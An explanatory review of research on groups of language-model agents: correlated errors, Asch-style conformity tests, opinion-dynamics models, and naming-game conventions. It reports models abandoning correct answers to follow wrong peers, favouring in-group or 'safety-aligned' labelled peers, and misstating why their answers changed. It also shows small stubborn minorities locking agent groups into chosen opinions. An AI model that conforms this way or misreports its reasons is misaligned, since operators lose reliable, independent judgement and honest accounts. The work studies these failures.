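### How many independent agents a group is worth

Researchers can also work out the effective number of agents for a group whose members never meet. If N agents have errors with an average correlation of r,

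effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

The formula comes from the fact that averaging N independent estimates divides the variance by N, while correlation between estimates cancels part of that reduction. If the correlation r is 0, the effective number is N, and if r is 1, it is 1. As N grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so when r is 0.7, a group of any size is equivalent to at most 1.43 independent agents.

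In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) used the formula to study groups of AI traders. The agents chose between a true and a false answer to questions about common misconceptions. The researchers ran copies of four small models separately and compared their errors.

| Pairs of agents | Average correlation | Worth of ten agents |
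|---|---|---|
| Mistral copies | 0.833 | 1.18 |
| GLM-4 copies | 0.682 | 1.40 |
| Qwen2.5 copies | 0.614 | 1.53 |
| Llama 3.1 copies | 0.588 | 1.59 |
| Same model, average | 0.679 | about 1.4 |
| Different models | 0.396 | 2.19 |

For the Mistral copies, the equivalent number of independent agents is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.833), or 1.18. Even agents running on different models were equivalent to little more than two independent ones.

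Begin and colleagues then let Llama copies bet on the answers in a simulated market, where each saw the current price before trading. In markets with no saboteurs, the correlation ranged from 0.60 to 0.68, compared with 0.59 for copies working alone. Most of the correlation was therefore present even when the agents had no price to follow. Markets of 5 to 40 agents were right 66% to 70% of the time, no better than one agent alone (70%).

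Changing the instructions made almost as much difference as changing the model. When each Llama copy had a different role, such as sceptic or domain expert, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44. So "built alike" has to mean having similar prompts as well as similar models.

Other tasks give similar numbers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.906 between two answers from one model on rough numerical estimates, which makes 30 copies equivalent to 1.10 independent agents. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models that judged the same items were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The formula cannot show where the correlation comes from. *Multi-agent Scaling Across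 Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) attributes the correlation among samples from one model to some questions being harder than others.

Large commercial models show the pattern too. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, so the three forecasters were worth about 1.2 independent ones. All three overestimated the chance of "yes". The correlation was 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

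Spiro contrasts this with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but that range comes from other research, and the measure can inflate the correlation. Two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors, because both would miss by the same amount in the same direction on every question. The correlation between human forecasters on the same 568 questions would have been a fairer comparison. Spiro also looked for signs that the models' biases had spread to people's forecasts on Metaculus after ChatGPT's release and found none, though the test could easily have missed a small effect.

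### Which stage of training makes models alike

Developers build a model in stages. *Pretraining* on a huge body of text produces a base model. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate example answers. In *preference training*, it learns to favour the kind of answer raters preferred. Researchers disagree about which of these stages makes models alike.

Begin and colleagues blame preference training. They compared versions of Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, saved before and after that stage. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger one. Because preference training was the step between the two versions, this is good evidence that it made Tülu's copies err together more often on these questions.

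Parikh's results point to an earlier stage, supervised fine-tuning. It moved the open model OLMo 3.1 much closer to the other models' answers, from 5.88 bits to 2.44, and preference training then moved it only to 2.18. Preference training moved the smaller Tülu model slightly away from the other models, from 5.62 bits to 5.75, and hardly changed the variety of its own answers.

Begin and colleagues test whether copies of one model make the same mistakes, while Parikh mainly tests whether a model answers like other companies' models. A training stage could make copies of one model more alike without making them more like other companies' models. The tasks also differ, and questions about misconceptions may bring out false beliefs that models picked up in pretraining. The title of Begin and colleagues' paper therefore goes further than their experiment supports. Preference training can make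 copies more uniform on some questions, but it may not be why different companies' models agree.

Pretraining also contributes. When Parikh gave base models a short list of the most popular answers in each category, they already ranked the overall favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Fine-tuning seems mostly to make models answer according to preferences they already have. Developers can still change the outcome. Two DeepSeek models built from the same base scored 1.61 and 3.23 bits. The first is among the more ordinary models, and the second ranks third for unusual answers.

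### What ten agents get wrong together

Suppose ten agents vote on whether a payment is fraudulent, each is wrong 10% of the time, and a majority of six decides. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least six are wrong together is

Σ C(10, j) × 0.1ʲ × 0.9¹⁰⁻ʲ, summed from j = 6 to 10,

which is about 0.015%, or one payment in 6,800. If the agents are identical and always answer alike, they are all wrong whenever one is, which is 10% of the time. The error rate of each agent is the same in both cases, but the group fails almost 700 times as often.

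Real groups fall between identical and fully independent agents. Suppose that ten agents all give the same answer on 40% of payments and answer independently on the rest, and that each agent is wrong 10% of the time in both cases. The correlation between any two agents' errors is then 0.4, close to what Begin and colleagues found between different models. The majority is wrong on 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 0.015% of payments, or about 4%. Other patterns with the same correlation give somewhat different figures, but moving from identical agents to a mixed group removes only part of the danger. The same calculation applies to a rule that all agents follow, though shared failure alone does not make a norm dangerous.

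*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Comparing the vote with the best model is somewhat unfair, because weak models can lower the majority's score and an operator may not know in advance which model is best. Even so, if 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right on more than 99% of questions.

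## The view that agents follow one another

If an agent answers a question correctly on its own but gives a wrong answer after reading that other agents chose it, shared origin cannot explain the change. Researchers who attribute agreement to influence look for such changes by comparing the answers an agent gives alone with those it gives after seeing other agents' answers.

### Asch's test with a model as the student

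*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) adapted Asch's experiment to 11 language models and 3,299 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered first alone, then again after seeing scripted answers from six other "agents". As in Asch's experiment, the subject answered last.

In the simplest test, all six peers gave the same wrong answer. Two longer tests gave the peers a history. In the *trust* test, they answered several earlier questions correctly and then gave a wrong answer to the last one. In the *doubt* test, they answered the earlier questions wrongly and the last one correctly. Nobody told the subject which answers were right. Weng and colleagues then calculated

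conformity rate = (questions right alone but wrong with peers) / (questions right alone).

For the largest model in each of five families, the average rate was 23.5% in the simple test, 31.3% in the trust test and 47.2% in the doubt test. In the doubt test, the peers were right on the last question, so a model that got it wrong had moved away from them, which is not conformity in the usual sense.

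Even the 23.5% may overstate how often models followed their peers, because it includes every wrong answer, not only the one the peers gave. A model that answers partly at random would also get some of the same questions wrong on a second attempt without any peers.

The models varied a great deal. When the peers were wrong, Qwen2 7B got 95.3% of its previously correct answers wrong, while the larger Qwen2 72B got 28.9% wrong. Llama 3.1 70B got only 9.2% wrong in that test but did badly in the doubt test (73.5%).

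Weng and colleagues also asked two models to explain why their answers had changed. Llama 3 70B acknowledged the peers' influence in 160 of 254 cases, but Qwen2 72B did so in only 7 of 260. This is another reason not to rely on an agent's own explanation.

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) later used a stricter measure in *LLMs Trust Their Own*. They tested 12 open models on nine tasks, with seven scripted peers. They scored only questions that the model had solved alone, and counted only switches to the peers' wrong answer. Each model always gave its most likely answer, which removed most of the random variation.

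On average, the models conformed in 13.3% of cases. The six models that solved at least 70% of the questions on their own conformed in 10.4%, well below the 32% that Soffer and colleagues cite for Asch's students. The comparison is loose, because the students judged lines by eye while the models mostly answered science and logic questions. When the researchers drew Asch's lines with rows of text characters, five of the 12 models, all of them small, conformed more than 32% of the time.

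Each model tended to conform most on the tasks that models found hardest. Informational influence would produce this pattern, since an agent unsure of its own answer has more to learn from others. Telling the models to reason before answering halved the average conformity rate, to 6.7%.

A lone dissenter had much less effect than in Asch's experiment. When one of the seven peers gave the right answer, average conformity hardly changed (14.1%, compared with 13.3%). The four largest models conformed slightly less, but five of the smaller ones conformed more. Small and medium-sized models mostly kept to the wrong answer until the correct peers were close to a majority.

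### Who the peers are

Soffer and colleagues also told the models which group they and their peers belonged to. Some of the groups were real, such as AI systems and humans. Others were arbitrary. A model read that it was in "Group Blue" and that other participants were in Group Blue or Group Green.

| Groups | Wrong peers in the model's own group | Wrong peers in the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
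| AI and human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Own model family and GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% |

Without labels, the rate was 13.3%. The rates for human peers and for peers of the model's own family differed from this, but the differences could be due to chance.

The colour labels had a large effect even though they carry no information about who is likely to be right. An agent that treated its peers' answers purely as evidence would ignore the labels. Soffer and colleagues suggest that models learned this behaviour from human writing, where people often trust insiders and doubt outsiders. If so, a model can reproduce the pattern without wanting approval.

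Labels also changed the effect of a dissenter. When a model's own group was wrong, a correct answer from a single peer in the other group made the model more likely to conform to the error, raising the rate to 21.4%. Models also responded to unverified credentials, following wrong peers 19.6% of the time when the prompt described them as "safety-aligned", compared with 6.2% when it described them as "unaligned". Reasoning before answering removed most of the group effects, but they would return if an operator turned reasoning off to save money.

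Without such labels, the influence may not be distinctly social. Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, asked models to revise an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 after seeing another value. DeepSeek V4 Pro moved its opinion by 0.47 points for each one-point change in a peer's stated opinion, and by 0.50 points when the same value appeared as a number with no source. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 0.11 and 0.09. The models seem to treat an unlabelled peer's opinion like any other text, and a group label can change how much weight they give it.

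### What a single conformity rate hides

Suppose two models each conform 20% of the time. The first follows its peers on a random fifth of its attempts at every question. The second always follows them on a fifth of the questions and never on the rest. If ten copies of each model faced wrong peers, about two copies of the first would answer each question wrongly, so a majority vote would usually still be right. All ten copies of the second would answer wrongly on one question in five.

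To tell such cases apart, researchers have to ask the same question many times. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, gave six recent models ten sentences with a missing word. Each model filled each blank 100 times to establish which words it preferred. It then answered a multiple-choice version, first alone and then after up to ten scripted peers had all picked the word it chose less often.

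One sentence described hikers who had heard stories of a "______ view at the top". Alone, GPT-6 Sol always chose "breathtaking" over "spectacular". When one peer chose "spectacular", the model did too in 9% of trials, and with two peers it did in 99%. It followed peers to "impressive" in at most 1% of trials and never to "obstructed". With two peers, the average across the three words is 33%, which is far from the rate for any one of them.

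The same pattern held across the models. With ten peers, the share of trials in which a model chose the peers' word rose by 49 percentage points when that word was another of the model's own preferred words. The increase was 30 points for a new word with nearly the same meaning, 24 points for one with a partly similar meaning, and zero for one with a very different meaning.

These shifts are not necessarily mistakes, since "spectacular" fits the sentence as well as "breathtaking". Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that peers could lead a model a long way through a series of small, plausible steps, but they did not test this.

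The average shift grew with the number of peers up to five, then changed by less than three points between five and ten. A model sometimes shifted less with ten peers than with five. GPT-6 Sol, for example, switched from "dread" to "anxiety" in 96% of trials with five peers and 68% with ten.

A model's response to one peer also doesn't reliably predict what a group will do. Among the five models that Yang studied most closely, DeepSeek V4 Pro moved most toward a single peer and Claude Opus 4.8 moved least. But when six copies of the same model debated in writing, the Claude copies nearly converged, while the DeepSeek copies stayed far apart. Across 16 models, how far a model moved when it faced several written arguments at once predicted the group's behaviour much better.

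Asch-type tests also don't capture how conformity spreads, because their scripted peers never change their answers. In a real population, an agent that switches joins the majority that the next agent sees. To predict herding, researchers therefore need to know how agents respond to every possible split, from a narrow majority such as 60 to 40 up to a unanimous group.

### From a rate to a response curve

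De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) measured this full range of responses in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*. They usually gave 50 agents, all running on the same model, a choice between two opinions, A and B. At each step, they picked one agent at random, showed it a list of what all the others supported, and asked which it wanted to support. The agent had no memory and could not see its own previous choice. The researchers gave the agents new random names and shuffled the list each time.

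They described the state of the group by its *collective opinion*, m. In a group of N agents, of whom N_A support A and N_B support B,

m = (N_A − N_B) / N.

The value of m is 1 if everyone supports A, −1 if everyone supports B, and 0 if the group is evenly split. In a group of 50 where 35 agents support B, m is −0.4.

De Marzo and colleagues then recorded how often an agent chose A at different values of m. For almost all models and topics, the results fitted the curve

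P(m) = ½ (tanh[β(m + h)] + 1),

where P(m) is the probability of choosing A and tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. Physicists use the same curve for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others and with any outside field.

The *majority force*, β, measures how strongly an agent responds to the majority. Suppose the agent has no preference of its own and 60% of the group supports A. If β is 2, the agent chooses A 69% of the time, so the majority tends to grow. If β is 0.5, it chooses A only 55% of the time, and the majority tends to shrink. The threshold between these two outcomes is a β of 1.

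The *bias*, h, measures which opinion the agent leans toward and how large a majority it takes to cancel that preference. An agent is undecided when m equals −h. If h is 0.1, a 55% majority for B cancels the agent's preference for A, and if h is 0.4, it takes a 70% majority.

Both numbers can be read from a straight line. Rearranging the formula gives

ln[P / (1 − P)] = 2β(m + h).

Plotting the left side against m gives a line with slope 2β that crosses zero at m = −h. The bias comes from agents that can see a group, so it is not the same as an independent baseline.

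### How a group gets stuck against its own bias

Suppose every agent leans toward A, so h is positive, but most of the group currently supports B. Whether the group recovers depends on what agents choose when they update. At a collective opinion of m, they choose A with probability P(m) and B otherwise, so their choices have an average value of

P(m) − [1 − P(m)] = 2P(m) − 1 = tanh[β(m + h)].

If this is higher than m, the group moves toward A. If it is lower, the group moves toward B. The group settles where the two are equal:

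m = tanh[β(m + h)].

With a small bias and a β above 1, this equation has three solutions. The group can settle near full support for either A or B. The middle solution is a tipping point, and the group moves away from it in either direction. As the bias h toward A grows, the tipping point and the resting point near B move closer together. At a certain value of h, they meet and disappear, and the group can no longer stay with B.

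The derivation of that limit, h_c, takes three steps.

1. When the two solutions meet, the curve tanh[β(m + h)] just touches the line m, so both have a slope of 1. The slope of the curve is β(1 − tanh²[β(m + h)]). At a resting point the tanh equals m, so β(1 − m²) = 1.
2. This gives m = −s, where s = √(1 − 1/β). The sign is negative because the group is on B's side.
3. Substituting −s for m in the equation for resting points gives −s = tanh[β(h − s)]. Applying the inverse function, artanh, to both sides gives −artanh(s) = β(h − s), and therefore

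h_c = s − artanh(s)/β.

When β is 2, s is 0.707, artanh(s) is 0.881 and the limit h_c is about 0.27. The limit is 0.14 when β is 1.5 and 0.43 when β is 3, so agents that follow the majority more strongly can stay stuck against a stronger bias. If β is 1 or less, agents can't get stuck in this way.

Take two groups with a β of 2 that both start at m = −0.9, with 95% of agents on B. One has a bias of 0.1, below the limit, and the other has a bias of 0.4, above it. If all agents updated at once, the average result would be:

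| Round | m when h = 0.1 | m when h = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| 1 | −0.92 | −0.76 |
| 2 | −0.93 | −0.62 |
| 3 | −0.93 | −0.41 |
| 4 | −0.93 | −0.02 |
| 5 | −0.93 | 0.64 |
| 6 | −0.93 | 0.97 |

The group with the weaker bias settles with about 48 of 50 agents on B, even though each agent would lean toward A if the group were evenly split. The group with the stronger bias returns to favouring A. When agents update one at a time, as in the experiments, both groups change more gradually but reach the same outcomes.

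The stuck group would have recovered if it had started with fewer than about 60% of its agents on B, so its final opinion depends on its history as well as its members. A small group could escape through a long run of unlikely choices, so "stuck" means stable for a very long time rather than permanently.

### What happened with real models

De Marzo and colleagues fitted the curve for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. Most pairs were political or social, but a few were harmless, such as cats and dogs.

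One pair of opinions was "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups running on Google's Gemma 3 27B consistently settled on self-identification when they started evenly split. When 35 of the 50 agents started on biological sex classification, the outcome varied between runs, and when 45 did, nearly every run stayed there. Gemma groups always settled on "renewable energy" over "fossil fuels", no matter how many agents started on each. Groups running on Llama 3.1 8B did not get stuck on the opinion most agents started with in the gender pair.

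More than 60% of the opinion pairs were inside the stuck region for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. To check the prediction, the researchers chose 20 pairs at random for each model and ran ten groups per pair, with 95% of agents starting against the bias. The calculated limit separated the pairs that stayed stuck from those that recovered.

De Marzo and colleagues call the stuck state "collective misalignment", by which they mean that a group holds the opposite of the opinion it would choose if it started evenly split. The opinion the group holds need not be wrong or harmful.

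The S-shaped curve appeared with five prompts, three randomness settings and groups of 20 to 500 agents. Changing the prompt moved some pairs into or out of the stuck region, so the exact shares depend on the wording. Larger groups tended to have a weaker bias and an equal or stronger majority force, which would make them at least as likely to get stuck.

Larger models within a family also tended to follow the majority more. This seems to contradict Weng and colleagues, who found that larger models were more independent. The results probably differ because Weng's questions had right answers. Soffer and colleagues found that size reduced conformity mainly because larger models could solve more of the problems, and that advantage doesn't apply to a choice with no right answer, such as between cats and dogs.

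Outsiders can deliberately push a group into a stuck state. De Marzo and colleagues added stubborn agents, which always supported one opinion, and later removed them. Thirty-five stubborn agents moved a group of 50 to "biological sex classification", and the group kept that opinion after the stubborn agents left. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

The formula also predicts how many stubborn agents it takes. If their number is z times the number of regular agents and they all support B, the regular agents respond to the average of everyone they see:

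m = tanh[β((m − z)/(1 + z) + h)].

With a β of 2 and an h of 0.1, a group of 50 that supports A switches to B once there are about 15 stubborn agents, and it stays with B after they leave. With an h of 0.4, the switch takes about 37 stubborn agents, and the group returns to A after they leave. These predictions closely matched the measured tipping points across the models. In some cases, a stubborn minority of less than 10% was enough to switch the group.

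### How far the curve applies

These groups were much simpler than most teams of working agents. The agents had only two options, saw everyone's opinion and had no memory, and each population ran on a single model. A population of mixed models would have several values of β and h, so one calculated limit would not describe it. The agents also had no evidence apart from the list of opinions. An agent that had run its own tests might give the list less weight.

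With fewer neighbours, an agent's answers can depend mostly on its own bias. In *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, De Nobili (2026) placed copies of three small models on a grid, where each saw only the "yes" or "no" of its four nearest neighbours. A similar curve showed that the models' own preference for one answer far outweighed their neighbours' influence. Llama 3.1 8B responded most to its neighbours, at the setting with the least randomness. Converted to De Marzo's terms, its β was about 1.4 and its h about 2. An h above 1 means that even a unanimous group cannot cancel the agent's preference. With these values, the agent would keep its preferred answer about 94% of the time when all four neighbours disagreed, so nearly all the agreement on such a grid comes from shared bias.

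Memory and the pattern of contact may also affect whether a shift lasts. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026), when agents met in pairs and remembered only their last few meetings, the group's average returned toward its earlier level after outside pressure ended.

Agents that exchange arguments still influence one another, though not always towards agreement. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) describes an experiment in which groups of ten agents discussed subsidies for electric cars for 20 rounds. Each agent had its own persona and remembered its recent opinions. After every round, a survey scored each agent's view from −1 to 1. The researchers also ran the groups without discussion.

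The standard deviation of the agents' views started at 0.47. For Claude Opus 5, it fell to 0.16 with discussion and 0.14 without, so the agents converged just as much when they never saw one another's views. For GPT-4.1, it fell to 0.34 with discussion but rose to 0.60 without, so those agents converged only when they discussed their views.

The clearest sign of influence came from agents with personas firmly committed to one side. Without discussion, every agent in all five models tested stayed on its side for the full 20 rounds. With discussion, 40% of the Claude Opus 5 agents did not end on the side they started on, while GPT-4.1 agents formed two lasting camps. The agents in the no-discussion groups also didn't write statements, so writing them may account for some of the change.

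## The view that shared conventions help agents work together

Researchers who hold this view argue that agents often need to converge in order to coordinate. If nine agents write dates with the year first, for example, the tenth should too. Following peers on a convention like this is usually not a mistake, unlike following them to a wrong answer.

The argument applies when matching matters more than which option the agents match on. Suppose two agents each choose one of ten labels for a shared file. Both gain 100 points if they match and lose 50 if they don't. If they choose at random, they match 10% of the time, so each can expect

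0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 50 = −35 points.

With a convention, each agent gets 100 points every time, whichever label they all use. These agents lose no evidence by copying one another, because none of them had any evidence that one label was better. They also don't have to negotiate with every new partner.

This leaves the question of whether agents can arrive at a convention when nobody announces one.

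### The naming game

Researchers study this question with the *naming game*, in which players try to pick the same name as a partner. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) usually ran it with 24 copies of one model and ten letters as the possible names. Each round has five steps.

1. A program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent reads the rules, a shuffled list of the letters, and a record of its last five encounters, which shows its own letter, its partner's letter and the points.
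3. Each agent picks a letter without seeing the other's choice.
4. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
5. Each agent adds the result to its memory and drops the oldest entry once it holds more than five.

The program then picks another pair. No agent sees what the whole group is doing. The prompt describes a game between two players and does not mention a group, so an agent cannot tell that its partner keeps changing. Agents earn points for matching their partner and get nothing extra if all 24 agree.

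The first few encounters mostly fail. An agent that fails tends to switch to its partner's letter, and an agent that succeeds tends to repeat its own. In a version with only two letters, Llama 3.1 agents switched after 97.3% of first-round failures and repeated their letter after 99.4% of first-round successes. A letter that becomes slightly more common therefore produces more matches, and each match makes both agents likely to use it again.

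All the populations reached a single convention. Those running on Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so by about round 15, when each agent had played no more than about 30 times. Those running on Llama 2, the oldest of the four models, took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached consensus, at a similar speed, and so did populations choosing from all 26 letters.

### Did the models already know the game?

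Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, offered the more mundane explanation that the agents might be reproducing a result described in their training data. Social scientists have written about such games for decades, and the training data includes their work. When Barrie and Törnberg described the rules to 14 models, most identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a choice that had worked. Many also predicted that the players would converge.

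The original researchers answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025). Every model they asked responded as if it were playing against one opponent. The advice to repeat what worked suits a two-player game, but it can prevent agreement in a group, because different pairs first match on different letters. If every agent had kept using the first letter that worked, the population would have stayed divided.

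This is a good reply to the claim that the models recited a known outcome. It does not show that agents would coordinate equally well on a problem unlike any in their training data, which Barrie and Törnberg suggest testing with a newly invented game. But someone who only needs agents to agree on a date format has little reason to care where the agents learned to coordinate.

### How a group acquires a preference

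If the ten letters are equally good, agents should converge on each about equally often. Instead, they converged on some letters far more often than others, and the favourites differed between models. In some cases, agents already preferred the winning letter. When they could choose from the whole alphabet, they converged on A, which most of them also picked when they had no memory of earlier rounds.

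Agents also developed preferences where they had none at first. In a game with only the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents picked M 50.8% of the time in their first encounter and 48.7% in their second, neither reliably different from 50%. In their third encounter, they picked M 56.3% of the time.

The difference came from how the agents read their memories. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 84.8% of the time. If the model treated the letters alike, an agent with the opposite history (Q against M, then M against Q) would choose Q just as often, but it chose Q only 45.1% of the time. Ashery and colleagues call the result *collective bias*, and it would not show up in an independent baseline taken from agents with empty memories.

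### How many dissenters it takes

Ashery and colleagues also tested how many agents it takes to overturn a convention. They started populations in full agreement on one letter and added *committed* agents, which always used the other letter, much like De Marzo's stubborn agents.

The whole population switched when there were enough committed agents, and settled into a mixture when there were fewer. The number required depended on the model and on which letter the population started with. In a Llama 3 population, a committed group of 2%, or about one agent in 48, was enough to overturn the less favoured letter. The largest group required was 67%, in a Llama 2 population. Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents. In similar experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%.

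For most models, the researchers counted a switch only if it happened within 30 rounds, so a smaller group might have succeeded eventually. The switches are still good evidence that the agents were not just repeating a fixed preference, because they had used one letter in every encounter they could remember and gave it up when their partners did.

### Agreement without a reward

In the naming game, agents have a reason to agree. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) removed that reason in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, which *Science Advances* published in August 2026. Their agents earned no points and were not told to agree. Each agent began with one of two meaningless options. The agents had no memory and updated one at a time from a list of everyone else's choices, as in De Marzo's later opinion experiments.

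In groups of 50, where each agent updated about ten times, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. The response curve described in the previous section fitted nearly all of the ten models with the bias h set to zero, so a single number, the majority force β, determines whether a group can agree.

The curve also shows why large groups find unanimity harder. When everyone supports the same option, an agent that updates still picks the other one with probability

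1 / (1 + e^(2β)), or roughly e^(−2β).

In a group of N agents, the expected number of dissenters at any time is therefore about N × e^(−2β). It falls below one when

β > ln(N) / 2.

This threshold rises with group size, from about 2 for 50 agents to about 3.5 for 1,000, but for most models the measured majority force weakened as the group grew. The *critical group size* is the size at which the measured force drops to the threshold. Above this size, the expected time to reach full agreement grows exponentially.

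The critical size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. Models that scored higher on a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning generally had larger critical sizes. The models counted long lists about as accurately as short ones, so miscounting does not explain why the majority force weakened.

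A group beyond its critical size can still mostly agree. With a β of 2, a group of 1,000 would settle with about 98% of its agents on one option, which would be enough for many practical purposes. With a β below 1, the group would have no lasting majority.

The weakening may also be a feature of older models. In De Marzo's later experiments on opinion pairs, which used mostly newer models, the majority force was at least as strong in larger groups as in smaller ones.

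De Marzo and colleagues compare these limits with *Dunbar's number*, an estimate that people can maintain about 200 personal relationships. By that measure, the strongest models coordinate "beyond human scale". The comparison is loose, because Dunbar's number concerns relationships, while the agents only read a complete list of choices and picked a letter. No people did the same task, and 1,000 people who could see a running tally might agree too.

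The study also leaves out most of what makes agreement useful. De Marzo told PsyPost that majority-following is "a basic ingredient of coordination, not coordination itself" (Dolan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*). The agents did not have to divide up work or understand each other's intentions.

### When several conventions survive

Agents at work usually deal with a few regular partners, so they may never meet most of the population. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, ran the naming game on eight fixed networks of 16 agents, with each agent linked to three others. In four of the networks, which were mostly loosely knit, any two agents were only a few links apart. The other four contained tight clusters with few links between them. The agents ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash and remembered their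 last 2, 5 or 10 encounters. The researchers completed 432 runs of 1,600 pairings each.

| Encounters remembered | Final match rate, loosely knit | Final match rate, clustered | Pairings to settle, loosely knit | Pairings to settle, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6% | 94.2% | 419 | 926 |
| 5 | 91.5% | 90.6% | 482 | 284 |
| 10 | 85.2% | 89.1% | 615 | 190 |

A run counted as settled once the number of letters in use stayed close to its final level, even if that level was two or three. After 200 pairings, the typical run had two or three letters in use, and only a minority had reached one. Clustered networks ended with more letters than loosely knit ones, and agents with longer memories kept more in both kinds of network.

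With longer memories, agents settled on a letter more slowly in loosely knit networks but faster in clustered ones. In a loosely knit network, agents with long memories still remember old encounters with letters that are falling out of use. In a cluster, an agent keeps meeting the same few partners, so a long memory fills with one letter and the cluster soon settles on it. Another cluster may settle on a different letter just as quickly.

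A population can have a high match rate despite such a split. Sixteen agents with three links each have 24 links in total. If half the network uses F, the other half uses J and only two links connect the halves, then 22 of the 24 links join agents that match, a match rate of 92%. Most failures to coordinate involve agents with links between clusters, and these agents did match their partners less often than other agents in the same network.

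Two local conventions are harmless if the clusters rarely need to work together. Failures will appear only when the clusters have to merge their files. An operator who wants one standard across a company may therefore have to mix the agents more widely, shorten their memories or announce the standard.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also compared two explanations of how the agents chose. An agent might repeat whatever had earned it the most points, or it might choose what it expected its next partner to choose. In the second case, if partners used a letter in a share b of the encounters it remembers, choosing that letter should earn

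100b − 50(1 − b) points.

Suppose an agent remembers five encounters. In four of them it played P and its partner played M, and in the other both played R. R is the only letter that has earned it points, with an average of 100, so an agent guided by its own rewards would choose R. But its partners played M in 80% of the encounters, so M should earn 70 points on average and R should lose 20. An agent guided by its partners' behaviour would therefore choose M. Partners' behaviour predicted the agents' choices better than their own rewards did at every memory length, as we would expect if agents keep to a convention because others do.

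### When the group chooses what its members would not

The case for conventions is strongest when the options are equally good and the outcome is arbitrary. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, *PNAS*, August 2026) shows that the outcome can be far from arbitrary. This follow-up to the 2025 study used four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, a Qwen model) and eleven pairs of words, such as "short" and "tall".

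Running thousands of live agents would have been slow and expensive, so the researchers measured how each model responds to every memory an agent could have. With two words, a remembered encounter can take four forms, because the agent and its partner may each have used either word. A memory of up to five encounters therefore has

1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365

possible states. For each state, the researchers recorded the probability that the model would choose each word, then simulated agents that followed those probabilities. The simulations closely matched tests with live agents.

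Interaction could amplify the agents' initial preferences, reverse them, or create a preference where agents had started out neutral. In one reversal, a single Llama agent with no memory leaned toward "straight" over "gay", but populations of six or more favoured "gay". The outcome also depended on the model. When choosing between "her" and "his", Phi and Qwen populations settled on "her" while GPT and Llama populations settled on "his", although the models' initial preferences were nearly identical.

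Larger groups settled on the same word more reliably. GPT-4o agents started with no preference between "White" and "African". Groups of 3 settled on "African" 59.9% of the time. That rose to 72.0% for groups of 10 and 98.1% for groups of 100, and groups of 1,000 were practically certain to settle on it.

Vote counting shows why size has this effect. If each voter has a 52% chance of picking A, A wins about 58% of elections with 25 voters, 90% of those with 1,001 and nearly all of those with 10,001. Likewise, a few lucky matches can decide the outcome in a small group of agents, but luck averages out in a large one, so any slight asymmetry in how the model reads its memories decides the outcome.

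The outcome became certain at population sizes ranging from 2 agents, for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White". A developer who tests ten agents and sees either word win might therefore conclude that either could win in deployment, when a population of thousands would always settle on the same one. Large Llama populations often reached no convention when choosing between "old" and "young", or between "less" and "more".

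These results seem to conflict with De Marzo's, where large groups had trouble agreeing. The results probably differ because De Marzo's agents read a list that grew with the group, while an agent in the naming game reads its last five encounters whether the population has 20 members or 20,000.

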